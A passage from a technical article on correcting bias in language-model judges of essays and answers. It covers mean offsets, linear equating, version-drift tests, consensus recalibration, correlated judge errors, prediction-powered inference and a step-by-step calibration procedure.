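The human standard is more trustworthy on the English essays, which two trained raters scored. For one set of essays, the pass mark was 4 out of 6 and the second rater's score was the standard. Uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays in that set, with a median of 66%, while the first rater wrongly failed 4%.

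A correction should target the quantity the developer needs. Suppose a judge gives ten answers the same score, but people would give six of them 8 out of 10 and the other four 3 out of 10. The average human score is 6, so a correction that matches this average gives all ten answers a 6. If the pass mark is 7, all ten fail, although six deserve to pass.

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), correcting judge scores against workers' ratings removed almost all of the bias in the average score. But when the researchers counted how many corrected scores passed the threshold for acceptable work, their estimate of the acceptable share was off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Estimating the probability of acceptance directly cut the error to 0.1 points or less. A constant that didn't use the judge's scores did about as well, so an accurate overall share doesn't show that the judge contributes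 anything.

### The error that remains

Running a judge more often barely reduces the error. Sunkavalli averaged three calls for each essay. In that study, random differences between calls have an estimated variance of 1,877, or 626 after averaging. The squared error of the uncorrected judges is 191², about 36,500, so removing all the remaining noise would lower the typical error only from 191 to 189 points.

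Nor can an offset repair a judge's disagreement about a particular essay. If a judge dislikes personal anecdotes and marks one essay down by 100 points for them, adding the same number to every score leaves that essay 100 points too low compared with the rest. Sunkavalli describes the error that remains after correction as disagreement of this kind, specific to each judge. The variance estimates suggest that it is a small part of the total:

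| Source of the remaining squared error | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Difference between the human score and the judges' shared view of the essay | 83% |
| One judge's disagreement with the other judges about particular essays and topics | 14% |
| Random differences between calls | 2% |

Averaging all twelve corrected judges would therefore lower the typical error only from 160 to about 147 points. The largest share of the error could come from mistakes the judges have in common, from errors in the human scores, or from both. A second human score for each essay would help separate these two sources.

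An offset also fails when severity varies with essay quality. The judges' severity on the Portuguese essays averaged 88 points. Adding 88 points to every essay's score would raise the weakest fifth from 62 to 150 points above the human scores and still leave the strongest fifth 128 points below them.

Part of that pattern is regression to the mean. Suppose every essay deserves 600 and the judge always gives 600, but the human scores are randomly 100 points too high or too low. The judge will then look 100 points too lenient on essays with a human score of 500 and 100 points too harsh on those with 700, even though all its scores are correct. A second, independent human rater's scores would average 600 in both groups, so the pattern would disappear if the judge were compared with that rater instead.

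Sunkavalli's check with a second rater confirmed the pattern on only two of the four sets of English essays. On those two sets, all eleven judges were harsher toward better essays, by a median of 0.72 points on a 5-point range and 3.28 points on a 12-point range. The pattern reversed on the long narratives, where the median judge was more lenient toward better essays by 2.04 points on a 25-point range. Developers therefore have to test for the pattern on their own task. Where it exists, linear equating can correct severity that changes steadily across the scale.

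Reducing halo requires changing how the judge works, because correcting each sub-score's average leaves the sub-scores just as correlated. When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with a separate call for each criterion, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed a drop. Sunkavalli did not report whether the separate sub-scores were also closer to the human ones.

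### Detecting a new version

A linking set also protects against shifts in scores when the judge model changes, such as the 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Sunkavalli found that correcting each version with its own 100 human-scored essays removed this drop on average. The random choice of essays would still leave an error of up to 13 points in 95% of cases.

A developer can detect a change without human scores by having both versions of the judge score the same 20 essays. Suppose the new version's scores are 45 points lower on average, and the changes in each essay's score have a standard deviation of 80 points. The standard error is 80/√20, or 17.9 points, so the average change is 2.5 standard errors from zero. The usual cutoff for 20 essays is about 2.1, so this would count as a real change.

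In Sunkavalli's simulations, this test detected each of the four larger version changes at least 86% of the time and gave a false alarm 4–6% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human scores was less sensitive, detecting the 133-point change 77% of the time with 20 essays.

### Recalibrating from the judges' consensus

Human scores are expensive, so some researchers use the judges' average as the standard instead. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models judge pairs of answers written by the same ten models. They used each judge's verdicts to calculate an Elo rating for every model. Under Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a model gains points by winning, and more points for beating a highly rated opponent.

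A small neural network then adjusted how many points each verdict was worth and how decisive a win it counted as. Its inputs described how similar the two answers were to each other and to the judge's own answer to the question, which could reveal a judge's preference for its own style. Training pulled each judge's ratings toward the average of all ten judges and used no human labels.

| Method, tested on 100 new questions | Spread between judges | Average correlation with human ratings |
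|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo ratings | 194 | 0.65 |
| Full method | 71 | 0.81 |
| Method without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Plain average of the judges | none | 0.89 |

The third row shows the danger of aiming for agreement among judges. Without information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other the most but agreed with people less than before any adjustment, a failure visible only in the comparison with human ratings.

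The plain average did better than the full method and needed no training. Once the network has been trained on many judges, the method could still help a developer who can afford to run only one. All these correlations are imprecise because they compare ratings of just ten models.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. Such errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges were wrong about the same pairs of responses. They estimated the number of independent judges that a panel is worth as

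n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two different prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss.

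A more independent panel is not always more accurate. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but its majority verdicts were right 91.5% of the time, while the three strong models from different companies reached 93.3% alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method.

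### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Developers often need only an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. Several recent methods correct this average without correcting any individual score. They combine a judge's verdicts on many answers with a small sample that people have also labelled.

Suppose that a judge marks 1,000 answers as right or wrong and people check a random 100 of them. People accept 60 of the 100. The judge accepts 54 of those 60 and wrongly accepts 12 of the other 40, so it accepts 66 in all. Among the 900 unchecked answers, it accepts 69%. The methods all start from the human figure, 60%, and adjust it because the judge rated the unchecked answers slightly higher:

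estimate = 60% + λ × (69% − 66%).

They differ in the weight λ that they give to the judge.

| Method | λ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 63% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.58 | 61.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.67 | 65% |

Ordinary prediction-powered inference uses the judge's 3-point difference in full, while the tuned version multiplies it by a weight, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. An uninformative judge therefore gets almost no weight. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the Rogan–Gladen correction for language model judges. This correction sets λ to 1/J, where J measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. The judge here accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, so J is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. J approaches zero as a judge gets closer to guessing,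 which makes the correction extremely unstable for poor judges.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 human choices, and the methods could use 10% of them. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The judges in this test were too inaccurate to improve the estimates. By a standard calculation, the 41 to 49 human choices alone would have given an interval about 23 to 26 points wide.

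Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for predicting when a judge is worth using:

effective number of labels = L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)),

where L is the number of human labels, N is the total number of items and ρ here is the correlation between the judge and people. With 50 labels, 1,000 items and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge makes the 50 labels worth about 81. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The essay judges in Sunkavalli's study, with correlations around 0.5, have a ρ² of about 0.25, which would raise 50 labels to only 66.

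Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition under comparison. The labelled items should be a random sample that is not used to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the labelled items than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

Judge scores can still need the correction when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, false alarms were most common, by most measures of agreement, when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge with a small bias toward one condition produces a precise estimate of a difference that doesn't exist.

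Sharing one set of labels between models is risky too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind. The judge's discrimination (J) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates could describe the judge's performance on both models. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma higher but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

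### What each method needs

| Method | Human scores needed | What it corrects | What it assumes about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus recalibration | None | Each judge's ratings | Errors differ between judges and mostly cancel |
| Facet model without a linking set | None | Differences in severity | The panel's average severity is right |
| Mean offset | 10 to 100 | Individual scores | A judge's error is the same for every response |
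| Linear equating | About 100 | Individual scores | The error changes steadily along the scale |
| Flexible reshaping | About 1,500 | Individual scores | The error depends only on the judge's score |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | One set, if models share it | An average | The judge's error rates are the same for every model |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | At least 30 per model | An average | The labelled items are a random sample |

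Methods that use human scores can remove severity that all the judges share. But they treat the human scores as correct, so they pass on any bias the human raters have.

### Is there enough data to fit a model?

Facet models belong to item response theory, the family of statistical models that estimate hidden qualities from answers or ratings. Researchers developed the usual fitting methods for tests with many people and a moderate number of questions, but AI data often cover a handful of models and thousands of items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four fitting methods across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks.

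The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Methods fast enough for them could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. The simulations concern models that answer questions, not judges that rate responses, so they don't establish how many judges a panel needs, though four is a small number.

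A developer can run a similar check by inventing plausible severities and qualities, simulating ratings from a panel of the same size, and fitting the model to those ratings. If the fitted severities are far from the invented ones, the estimates from real ratings will be unreliable too. When every judge has scored every response, each judge's average score is a good second check, because the averages should rank the judges by severity in nearly the same order as the model does.

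### A procedure for correcting a judge

No published study appears to have tested the following sequence as a whole, but the evidence supports the individual steps.

1. **Remove needless context.** Leave earlier scores, attempt numbers and other metadata out of the prompt, and score one response at a time. Use a separate call for each criterion if the sub-scores matter.
2. **Test the context that has to stay.** Give the judge the same responses with and without it, and choose any numbers at random. A warning to ignore a number needs the same test, because it may only make the judge more lenient.
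3. **Score a linking set.** Have people score about 100 responses, drawn at random from those that the judge will rate. Include at least 30 from each model under comparison, and have two people score some of them independently. Set aside more human-scored responses for step 6, and don't use either group to improve the prompt.
4. **Fit the model and check it.** Have every judge score the linking set, and let the human scores fix the origin of the scale. Look for erratic judges, disordered thresholds, and severity that changes with quality or with the model that wrote the response.
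5. **Adjust the scores.** Start with a mean offset, and use linear equating if severity changes steadily along the scale. If only an average matters, use tuned prediction-powered inference instead.
6. **Validate on the responses set aside.** Compare the corrected scores' error with the error from giving every response the human average, and with the difference between two people. For a pass mark, count wrongful passes as well as wrongful fails.
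7. **Repeat after each model update.** Keep the old version's scores for at least 20 fixed responses, because the provider may withdraw it. Have the judge score them again on a schedule as well, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. If the scores have moved, return to step 2.
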